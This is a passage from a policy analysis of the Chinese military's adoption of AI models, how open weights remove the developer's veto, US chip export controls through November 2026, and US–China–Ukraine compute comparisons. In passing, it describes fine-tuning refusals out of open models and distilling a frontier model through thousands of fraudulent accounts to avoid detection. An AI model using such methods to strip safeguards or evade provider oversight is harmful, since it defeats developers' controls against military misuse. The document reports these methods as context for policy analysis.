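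These documents are strong evidence that units want the models and have money for them, but weak evidence that the PLA has put them into use, because a buyer can publish a request and never receive a working system. IBTimes UK reports, for example, that it is not publicly known whether the PLA received the bomb-disposal robot dogs it requested in November 2024. The congressional committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work and that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for it.

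Claims made at product launches deserve more suspicion. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour and is "powered by DeepSeek", according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks before. Driving depends mainly on cameras, sensors and control software, so the language model may do little more than interpret commands.

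Papers by military researchers are also uneven in quality. Cheung and Lau cite one claim that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 per cent less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, and another that it is one eighth of GPT-4's size. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training energy or size, so both comparisons rest on guesses. Experts at a PLA artillery academy found R1 too large for small drones and preferred the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same size. The experts may have been comparing cut-down versions, or they may not have worked with the models much.

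The best evidence of actual use comes from offices and hospitals. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team used DeepSeek in its research. DeepSeek has also become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its health care, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, cited in The Cipher Brief. The PLA may therefore be roughly where the Pentagon was in the early months of GenAI.mil, experimenting a lot and getting some useful office work done, but with no public proof of an effect in combat.

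### Why open weights remove the supplier's veto

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, meaning the numbers that make up the trained model. A military unit can download the file, copy it to a network with no internet connection and train it further on its own documents. The developer doesn't see what users type, can't switch the model off and may never learn that the unit has it. If the model refuses some requests, the unit's engineers can train much of that behaviour away.

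A licence does little to keep an open model out of military use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot built on Meta's open Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it could not take the model back. Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude either, but the Pentagon still needed a contract to use it lawfully and to get newer versions.

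Open weights make it hard to tell whether a company is helping the military, because the PLA can use a public file without anyone's consent. A State Department spokesperson, quoted in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but a tender that names DeepSeek does not prove it. The congressional committees had better evidence about Zhipu. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

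McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. DJI says it opposes the use of its drones in combat, and Unitree has denied selling to the PLA, but a PLA unit can buy either product from a dealer.

American developers that refuse to serve China cannot fully withhold their models from it. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, researchers in a military intelligence unit had GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks. This gave them a local tool for one task. GPT-3.5 was an old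 model by then, and nothing in the example suggests that they copied a frontier model's abilities.

The PLA still depends on companies in two ways. It would again need a developer's cooperation if that developer stopped publishing its best models. It also needs someone to install the models, and according to Cheung and Lau, private firms have won most of the contracts for this. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a company from Shanxi province that sells servers with Huawei chips and has clearance for classified projects. The PLA has since reportedly barred it from military procurement for a year for falsifying bidding documents.

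Open weights could help the Pentagon in the same way. It can download an open model from an American developer and run it without asking anyone, although it would usually have to accept a weaker model. Congress has banned the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

### The PLA's own obstacles

A downloaded model contains no information about the PLA's own units, stocks and plans, and the data the PLA could add is very uneven. Chinese ships, aircraft and satellites watch the waters around Taiwan every day, so the PLA should have plenty of material for training software that tracks ships. It has hardly any on how Chinese commanders decide under fire, because China fought its last large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. Simulation is the obvious substitute, and several of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues list are for virtual combat and drone simulators. But a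 model trained in a simulator will reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulator, and the PLA has no recent war to check them against.

According to Cheung and Lau, evaluations by Chinese defence institutes found that DeepSeek models responded at uneven speeds, gave results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and had been tested on too small a scale to support firm conclusions. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other analysts worried about data leaks and about officers following advice that nobody can explain.

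The PLA is also weak at joint command. An AI system that helps plan an attack on Taiwan would need data from the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force in compatible formats. The PLA set up its five joint theatre commands only in 2016. It created the Strategic Support Force to run space, cyber and information operations at the end of 2015, then replaced it with three smaller forces in April 2024. Chinese military writers have also complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Software that proposes decisions is therefore attractive, but these officers are badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

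Corruption purges have hit military procurement officials especially hard. Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department from 2017 to 2022, became defence minister, lost the post after seven months and was expelled from the Communist Party for bribery in 2024. Zhang Youxia, who ran military procurement before him, was the PLA's most senior general when the defence ministry announced an investigation of him in January 2026. After these purges, officials may prefer a safe purchase from a familiar state firm to an experiment with a start-up. The purges could eventually make procurement more honest, but for now they probably slow it down.

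### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, distinguishes "sprinters", who hold the frontier view and expect human-level AI soon, from "marathoners", who expect AI to spread gradually, sector by sector. He found few sprinters in China apart from DeepSeek, and little public sign that the Chinese state saw a breakthrough in human-level AI as a serious medium-term threat. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's were reportedly idle. He also thinks Chinese technologists have a reason to keep quiet, because the party sees human-level AI as a possible source of rival power.

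Official targets mostly concern adoption. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The openness of Chinese models also suggests a focus on adoption. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models that other developers have derived from Qwen. According to Luong, Chinese developers publish their models and charge little, which brings users, improvements and then more users. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would have good reason to forbid such publication, since each model also helps its rivals.

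There is also evidence on the other side. DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is human-level general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Webster reports a warning by Julian Gewirtz, a former American official, that Beijing might be secretly pursuing human-level AI. Webster also mentions that a vast military complex near the capital might one day house a data centre for it. Publishing models also suits a country that is behind, and Beijing could stop it if Chinese models took the lead.

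Beijing probably wants both widespread adoption and frontier AI, with adoption first. American intelligence agencies say it aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030, but it could pursue that goal through better products and wider use without betting on an intelligence explosion. Its emphasis could change quickly if a Chinese developer automated most of its own research, as Anthropic is trying to do. The government would not need a new doctrine to recognize the importance of that development.

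### Fusion and American contracting compared

In March 2025, about two months after the release of DeepSeek's R1, a military unit in Anhui province asked for a hacking practice range that could work with DeepSeek. Pentagon staff waited almost seven months for ChatGPT. The Chinese period ends when a unit asked for a system and the American one ends when staff could use it, so the two periods don't directly compare speed.

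In the earlier inequality, China is first if *d₁* is larger than *d₂* + *L*. If the lead *L* is six months and the PLA asks for a model two months after its release, the result depends on how long delivery takes:

| Months from request to use in China | *d₂* | China is first if *d₁* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 11 months |
| 6 | 8 | 14 months |
| 12 | 14 | 20 months |

A seven-month delay, as with ChatGPT, would keep the United States ahead in every row. An 18-month delay, the time Microsoft took to bring GPT-4 to top secret work, would put it behind in the first two rows and ahead in the third. Nobody outside China has published the delivery times needed to settle this, so the tenders are incomplete evidence that fusion makes the PLA faster.

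American forces can buy better models than the PLA can, although DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the Pentagon's report to Congress that Chinese developers narrowed the gap in 2024. The PLA can more easily keep the models it has because it can use an open model indefinitely, whereas the Pentagon can lose its supplier over a change of terms or a dispute, as happened with Claude.

The effects of military-civil fusion on innovation are harder to measure. Fusion gives a small Chinese firm a possible first customer, but the average contract, at $170,000, cannot pay for training a frontier model. Developers get that money from civilian customers and investors, and military ties can put some of it at risk. The Pentagon has listed Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as companies that support the PLA, according to Asia Times. The universities of Michigan and California, Berkeley, ended partnerships with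 Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua after a congressional report on military links. American military suppliers face fewer such problems abroad, but their own government can still act against them.

The Cipher Brief is right that a Chinese company has much less freedom to refuse its government than an American one, but its claim that Beijing could get what it wants "tomorrow" is much less convincing. Beijing can stop a company from doing something almost at once. When Washington cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy advanced Nvidia chips, Beijing quietly steered its large technology companies away from them. Getting a company to build something takes longer, even on Xi's orders, because its engineers need military data, security clearance and officers who can explain what they want. The American half of the claim is also too strong. The Defense Production Act already lets the president put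 military orders first, and in February 2026 the US armed forces were using Claude in a war without any new bill.

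## US controls on AI chips from 2022 to November 2026

Chinese developers need chips to build better models, and the best chips are American designs. Washington has tried to keep these chips out of China since October 2022. The policy rests on the frontier view that a country without enough compute cannot train the most capable models and will be a weaker power without them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, writes that the path to breakthrough AI "relies on amassing and leveraging vast 'compute'".

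The official aim of the controls was at first to restrict China's ability to modernise its military, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them. By 2026 the emphasis had moved to AI development. The newest rule should make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The controls could hinder Chinese frontier models without slowing the military's modernisation, so their effects on each need to be assessed separately.

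### Why chips are a point of control

Only a few companies can make chips fit for training frontier models. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also covers chips made in Taiwan with American technology. Washington therefore has to watch only a handful of firms to enforce its chip controls.

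Chips are also physical objects with a known performance, which BIS measures by total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can do in a second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 = 15,840.

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same, so a maker can't lower the score by quoting a different number format.

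TPP leaves out the speed of the links between chips and the speed of memory, both of which matter a great deal in practice. Slow links can hold back thousands of chips training one model together, and a chip answering users with a finished model often spends its time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia took advantage of these omissions.

### Rules and workarounds, 2022 to 2025

BIS's first rule, in October 2022, limited both the arithmetic speed and the link speed of exported chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost the same arithmetic speed as the banned chips. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link speed test with one for performance density, or total processing performance (TPP) relative to chip size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. BIS also required licences for exports to 43 countries, because Chinese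 buyers were ordering through third countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its best chip at the time but very fast memory.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts the chips Chinese customers bought. It converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its speed by an H100's.

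| Chip | Legal sales to China | Nvidia's change | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | Slower links | about 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | Slower links | about 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | late 2023 to April 2025 | Less arithmetic, fast memory | about 1.5 million | 224,000 |

These three chips account for about four fifths of the foreign computing power that China had bought legally. The H20 figure is too low for running finished models, a task at which ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100.

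In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into close allies with almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, arms-embargoed countries with none, and a middle group with a cap for each country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a small buyer could still get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chipmakers and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

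### Licensed sales to China

Trump first tightened the controls and then loosened them. He stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in August, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful.

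By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report summarised in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Alibaba could buy 75,000 and Tencent 150,000, although the Pentagon says both have ties to the Chinese military. If every approved chip had been delivered, China would have received nearly twice as much computing power as in all its earlier legal purchases.

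These approvals should alarm anyone who believes that compute decides who wins. The administration argues that the H200 is no longer the best chip, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that China should stay dependent on American technology. But a buyer can make up for older chips by buying more of them. A Blackwell B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 or H200, so Alibaba's 75,000 chips would equal about 30,000 B200s. The approvals probably mattered much less than their number suggests, because Beijing steered its companies away from the chips and Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

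### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile begun renting the chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the mid-2020s (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seemed to have trained some of their best models this way. It suggested that Washington might have deliberately allowed the practice so that it could watch what Chinese companies were doing, keep customers for American cloud services and keep the option of restricting it later.

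The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, ended that patience. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The government put the company on its trade blacklist only on 24 November 2026, twelve days after Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. (The board soon reinstated him.)

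BIS released an interim final rule on renting in the middle of that November. The agency took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (BIS (2026)). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign of a split inside the government. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

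- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will give more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or some twenty other places under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil join about 40 countries for which exporters need a licence whoever the buyer is. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.
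- Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator won't tell them, the law presumes that they knew of a violation.

A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which helps online shops and social media companies. It also repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

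Before the rule, BIS mainly checked whether a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In early November, Nvidia told operators that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,500 of them to a Chinese company and pass the old test. Under the new rule, the company would receive about 71 million TPP, six times the threshold, and the data centre would need a licence.

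The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It supported a bill to extend its powers, which passed the House but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. The rule also has a large gap. Selling chips to a company in the United States isn't an export, so a Chinese company can rent computing power in Virginia that, in Malaysia, it could rent only from a licensed data centre.

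### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. With B200s it would be about 300 chips. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence.

A cluster of 200,000 H100s, roughly the number of chips that Elon Musk's xAI had in Memphis in 2025, has a TPP of about 3.2 billion, or 264 times the threshold. A training run that took this cluster a month would take 758 H100s 22 years. Nobody can train a competitive frontier model with so few chips. It is also hard to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of a hundred places, because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, and BIS adds up the computing power of data centres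 that work together as one.

The threshold leaves room for quite good models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, which must also have used a lot of computing power. With 758 H100s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H800s, a Chinese company could stay under the limit and complete a final run of that size in about 154 days. V3 is already adequate for many military purposes.

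### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

ChinaTalk's estimate divides China's computing power by where it came from:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

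On these figures, China got about as much from smugglers as from lawful sales, and more from renting than from any other source. The ranges are wide because no one has reliable records. For example, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors alleged that executives of the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

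A smuggler usually needs a company in a third country that can lawfully order servers, a false declaration of their destination, and a forwarder to ship them on to China. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating shipments that may have followed this pattern. Smuggled chips are worth less than legal ones because Nvidia won't repair them. According to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Chinese companies have still built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but far too few to meet their needs.

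Estimates of how much computing power China rents differ by about a factor of two. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, argues that the limits on owning chips appear to work, but that renting from American cloud companies could add over 60 per cent to the computing power China has. ChinaTalk's figures imply 56 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the rented share of China's total at 24 per cent by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. That share implies that renting adds only 32 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on chips so far away. This doubt seems mistaken, because the chips that have to exchange data quickly are all in the same building, and the developer in China only sends instructions and collects the result.

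The new rule is meant to stop most of the renting, so the amount matters. Suppose it removes a share *f* of China's computing power, that nothing replaces it, and that the total would otherwise have doubled every *T* months. China then falls behind its previous path by

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

months. If the total doubles every year, losing 24 per cent sets China back by about five months, and losing 36 per cent, ChinaTalk's share, by about eight. That is about as long as the present gap between American and Chinese models. It is an upper estimate, since some operators will get licences and some customers will hide who they are, and a model's quality does not depend on computing power alone.

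Chinese chips are the obvious replacement for Nvidia's. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want, and the Wall Street Journal puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Separate American controls on chipmaking machines hold Huawei back more than the ban on Nvidia's chips does. These controls get less attention in Washington's debates over Nvidia, but they may be the more effective half of the policy. Without them, the chip ban would mostly have created a protected market for Huawei.

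### Distillation and efficiency

A developer that is short of chips can also learn from someone else's model through distillation. In outline, the developer trains an ordinary model of its own, then sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, often through many accounts so that the owner does not notice. It saves the answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the failed experiments and the expert-written examples that taught it to answer well.

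Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, concludes that distillation very probably explains a significant part of China's progress, because it eases China's main shortage. He mentions Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests. But he reaches his conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations, and does not measure how much the copied answers helped.

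His most striking example also makes distillation look cheaper than it is. He writes that Stanford researchers spent $600 in 2023 to imitate a Llama model that had cost $82,000 to train. But they started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained, and the $600 paid only for teaching it to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model. A Chinese developer that wants to distil a frontier model still needs a strong model of its own to start with, which takes a lot of computing power.

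Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leading developer, but it can't easily put the follower ahead, because a leader has no better model to copy. Chip controls don't directly stop distillation. Only the American developers can do that, by checking their customers, limiting suspicious use or keeping a model private.

Scarcity has also led Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 activates only a small part of the model for each word it processes, uses low-precision numbers, and relies on custom software to get around the H800's slow links. Such gains are the usual argument that the controls backfired, but DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company with a hundred times as many chips can use them too. If both sides become three times as efficient, the ratio of their effective computing power doesn't change. Efficiency does help the follower reach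 any fixed level of capability sooner, which matters most if a model only has to be good enough for the job.

### Effects on Chinese frontier models

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an updated version. In mid-November DeepSeek restricted the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free chips for training. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research in the past year. A surge in demand can also cause a shortage, and American companies ration their models too, but the engineers' accounts are consistent with the expected effect of the controls.

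These shortages affect the use of AI as well as training. China's AI Plus plan requires a lot of computing to run the AI that is meant to be in phones, offices and factories by 2030. Supporters of the fielding view therefore also have a reason to favour some chip controls, particularly on chips like the H20 that are good at running models.

Even so, Chinese models have stayed close to the American frontier. The most capable open ones are still about half a year behind, and the gap on AISI's hacking tests narrowed during 2025 and 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group all trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If he is right, the controls had serious gaps, and China's best models are weak evidence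 of what its developers could do without American chips.

### Does the PLA need controlled chips?

Much military AI needs very few chips. A model that finds vehicles in drone footage can be trained on a handful of ordinary graphics cards in days, then runs on a small processor aboard the drone. Neither the cards nor the processor comes near the limits in the US rules. The main difficulty is getting enough labelled footage of the right kind, as it was for Project Maven.

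Language models need more chips, but an army can use one that somebody else has trained. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 fits in the memory of one server with eight H200s. The PLA would need 8,000 chips to give such a server to each of 1,000 headquarters. Smugglers may have brought more than 17 times that number into China in 2024, according to a median estimate from CNAS cited by ChinaTalk. The PLA could also use Huawei's chips instead of smuggled ones. Eight of Huawei's better chips have enough memory for the same model, and 8,000 would be about 1 per cent of the company's planned output for the year.

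Some military uses depend on large amounts of computing power. A force might run thousands of copies of a model around the clock to read intercepted messages, or simulate millions of battles to train the software that steers a drone swarm. Hacking also improves with more computing power, and it is the military use where having the best model matters most. The controls could hurt the PLA in these areas, particularly if a Chinese developer cannot match the next jump in American models' hacking ability.

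For most other purposes, the controls can affect the PLA only by lengthening *L*, the American lead in models. If the PLA takes seven months less than American forces to field a model, lengthening the lead from six months to nine lets American forces field it before the PLA does. But if one force takes two years longer than the other, the extra three months don't change which fields it first.

### Have the controls worked?

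The case that the controls have worked is that China has excellent engineers, plenty of electricity and a government that wants to lead the world in AI, yet its companies still trail and still ration their products. Those companies have also paid middlemen, taken legal risks and moved their training to Malaysia to get American chips, which they would hardly have done if Huawei's were good enough. In response to the complaint that controls drive China to make its own chips, Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says Beijing had already decided to do so.

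Critics can cite the same facts. After four years of controls, the US lead is about six months, and by ChinaTalk's figures more than half of China's computing power came from smuggled or rented chips. The PLA can download the models trained on these chips. Nvidia lost a large market, and Huawei gained customers who might otherwise have ignored it. The newest rule adds costs for US partners such as Malaysia, where data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

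The controls have probably slowed Chinese frontier developers by some months, but there is little sign that they have slowed the PLA. The effect on developers is uncertain because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips. If Chinese developers are six months behind, they might have been only one month behind without the controls, or still six.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, may help settle this, because the company has reportedly been training it on Huawei's chips. If V5 arrives without a long delay and is about as far behind as its predecessors were, American chips matter less than US officials believe. A late or weak V5 would be evidence that the controls work, though bad software for the Huawei chips could also explain it. The fairest test of the new rule will be models whose training starts after 17 February 2027, when the 90 days for existing data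 centres run out. Earlier models may have used rented Blackwells.

A smuggled B200 that costs little more in Shenzhen than in Singapore would suggest that the controls barely restrict supply to China. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of renting a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, fell by 7 per cent to $7.19 an hour between the end of October and late November. The price was already falling before the rule, so the drop is weak evidence that Chinese customers are leaving.

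The PLA's own tenders would be the most useful evidence of whether the controls affect it. They would show an effect if units began to accept smaller models, cancel server orders or wait longer for delivery because their suppliers had no chips. In the notices published so far, units mostly ask for models they can already download.

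## The United States, China and Ukraine compared by weapons, models and chips

The United States has most of the world's AI chips and the best models, and China comes second in both. Ukraine's soldiers have used AI-guided weapons in combat more than almost anyone else, though few people would list the country among the leading AI powers. The order of the three countries therefore depends on whether one counts weapons or models and chips.

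In the table below, the estimates of computing power come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Huawei Horinger*. The scores come from Arena (2026), a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The investment figures come from two editions of Stanford's AI Index, the newer one as reported by Caixin Global (2026). The drone figures come from Ukrainian and American officials.

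| Measure | United States | China | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small military drones | Army buying about 50,000 a year (November 2025) | no reliable figure for the PLA, but Chinese firms make most civilian drones | 4.5 million planned for 2025 |
| AI in targeting | over 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours (February 2026) | tenders and tests, no confirmed combat use | drones that lock on to a target, software that searches satellite images (2026) |
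| Best Arena score (22 November 2026) | 1,527 | between 1,481 and 1,493 | no frontier model |
| Average lag on Epoch AI's capabilities index (2023 to 2025) | leader | 7 months | no frontier model |
| Share of AI computing power added since 2022 (October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | negligible |
| A very large data centre, in H100-equivalents (November 2026) | Colossus 2: about 1.2 million | Horinger: 81,000 | none |
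| Private investment in AI | $109 billion in 2024, $286 billion in 2025 | $9 billion in 2024 | small |

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, but its models are only about seven months ahead.

### Who has the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips ended up, and its 10 per cent for China includes chips made in China. Elbaum and others still cite shares of about 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025. The two counts used different methods, so the difference between 15 and 10 per cent does not show that China's share fell by a third. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also worked with Epoch's data, treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of China's systems. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures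 electricity instead of calculations and gets about 11 per cent for China.

China's share of the world's AI computing power changes much more if one counts the chips Chinese companies use instead of the chips inside China. The AI Index by Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimates, discussed in the previous section, add up to about 1.8 million inside China, or 11 per cent. Chinese companies also rented about 1.0 million abroad, which brings their share to about 17 per cent. Epoch AI's higher median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 instead of 452,000, would add another percentage point.

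Chip counts also include idle chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI estimated its size from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the planned capacity of the site's next building by about a quarter, because only 76 per cent of the racks in the area reportedly have machines in them. Few estimates make this correction, although reports of idle Chinese data centres are common. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger may not be China's largest site, so this comparison could overstate the American advantage.

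Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but only by rated speed, which Epoch AI warns may not match real performance. Chinese engineers still queue for Nvidia chips and seem to share that doubt.

The American figure has a different weakness, because the government owns very little of that computing power. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers either, according to the same source. It is used to recommend videos, sort advertisements and serve ordinary business customers. In a long war Washington could redirect some of it under the Defense Production Act, but in peacetime the Pentagon gets what it can buy.

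The United States also depends on TSMC's factories, so a war in Taiwan would cut off American chip supplies. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as the United States.

The AI Index's investment figures count only private money going into companies, so they leave out Chinese state funds and most of what the big American technology companies spend on their own data centres.

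### How far behind are Chinese models?

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena with 1,503 points, 2.7 per cent more than the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, which had 1,464. This 2.7 per cent lead is the most quoted figure. Fortune (2026) reports that the gap in May 2023 was more than 300 points. On this evidence Stanford HAI (2026) concluded that the American lead over China "has effectively closed".

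The percentage itself means nothing, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent and nothing else would change. What counts is the difference in points, *d*, which gives the chance that a voter prefers the stronger model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

When two models on Arena are 300 points apart, voters choose the higher-scoring one 85 per cent of the time. When they are 39 points apart, the figure is only 56 per cent. On 22 November 2026 the top fifteen models were all American, with scores from 1,527 down to 1,493. The best Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 1,481. It was 34 to 46 points behind, about the same as in March.

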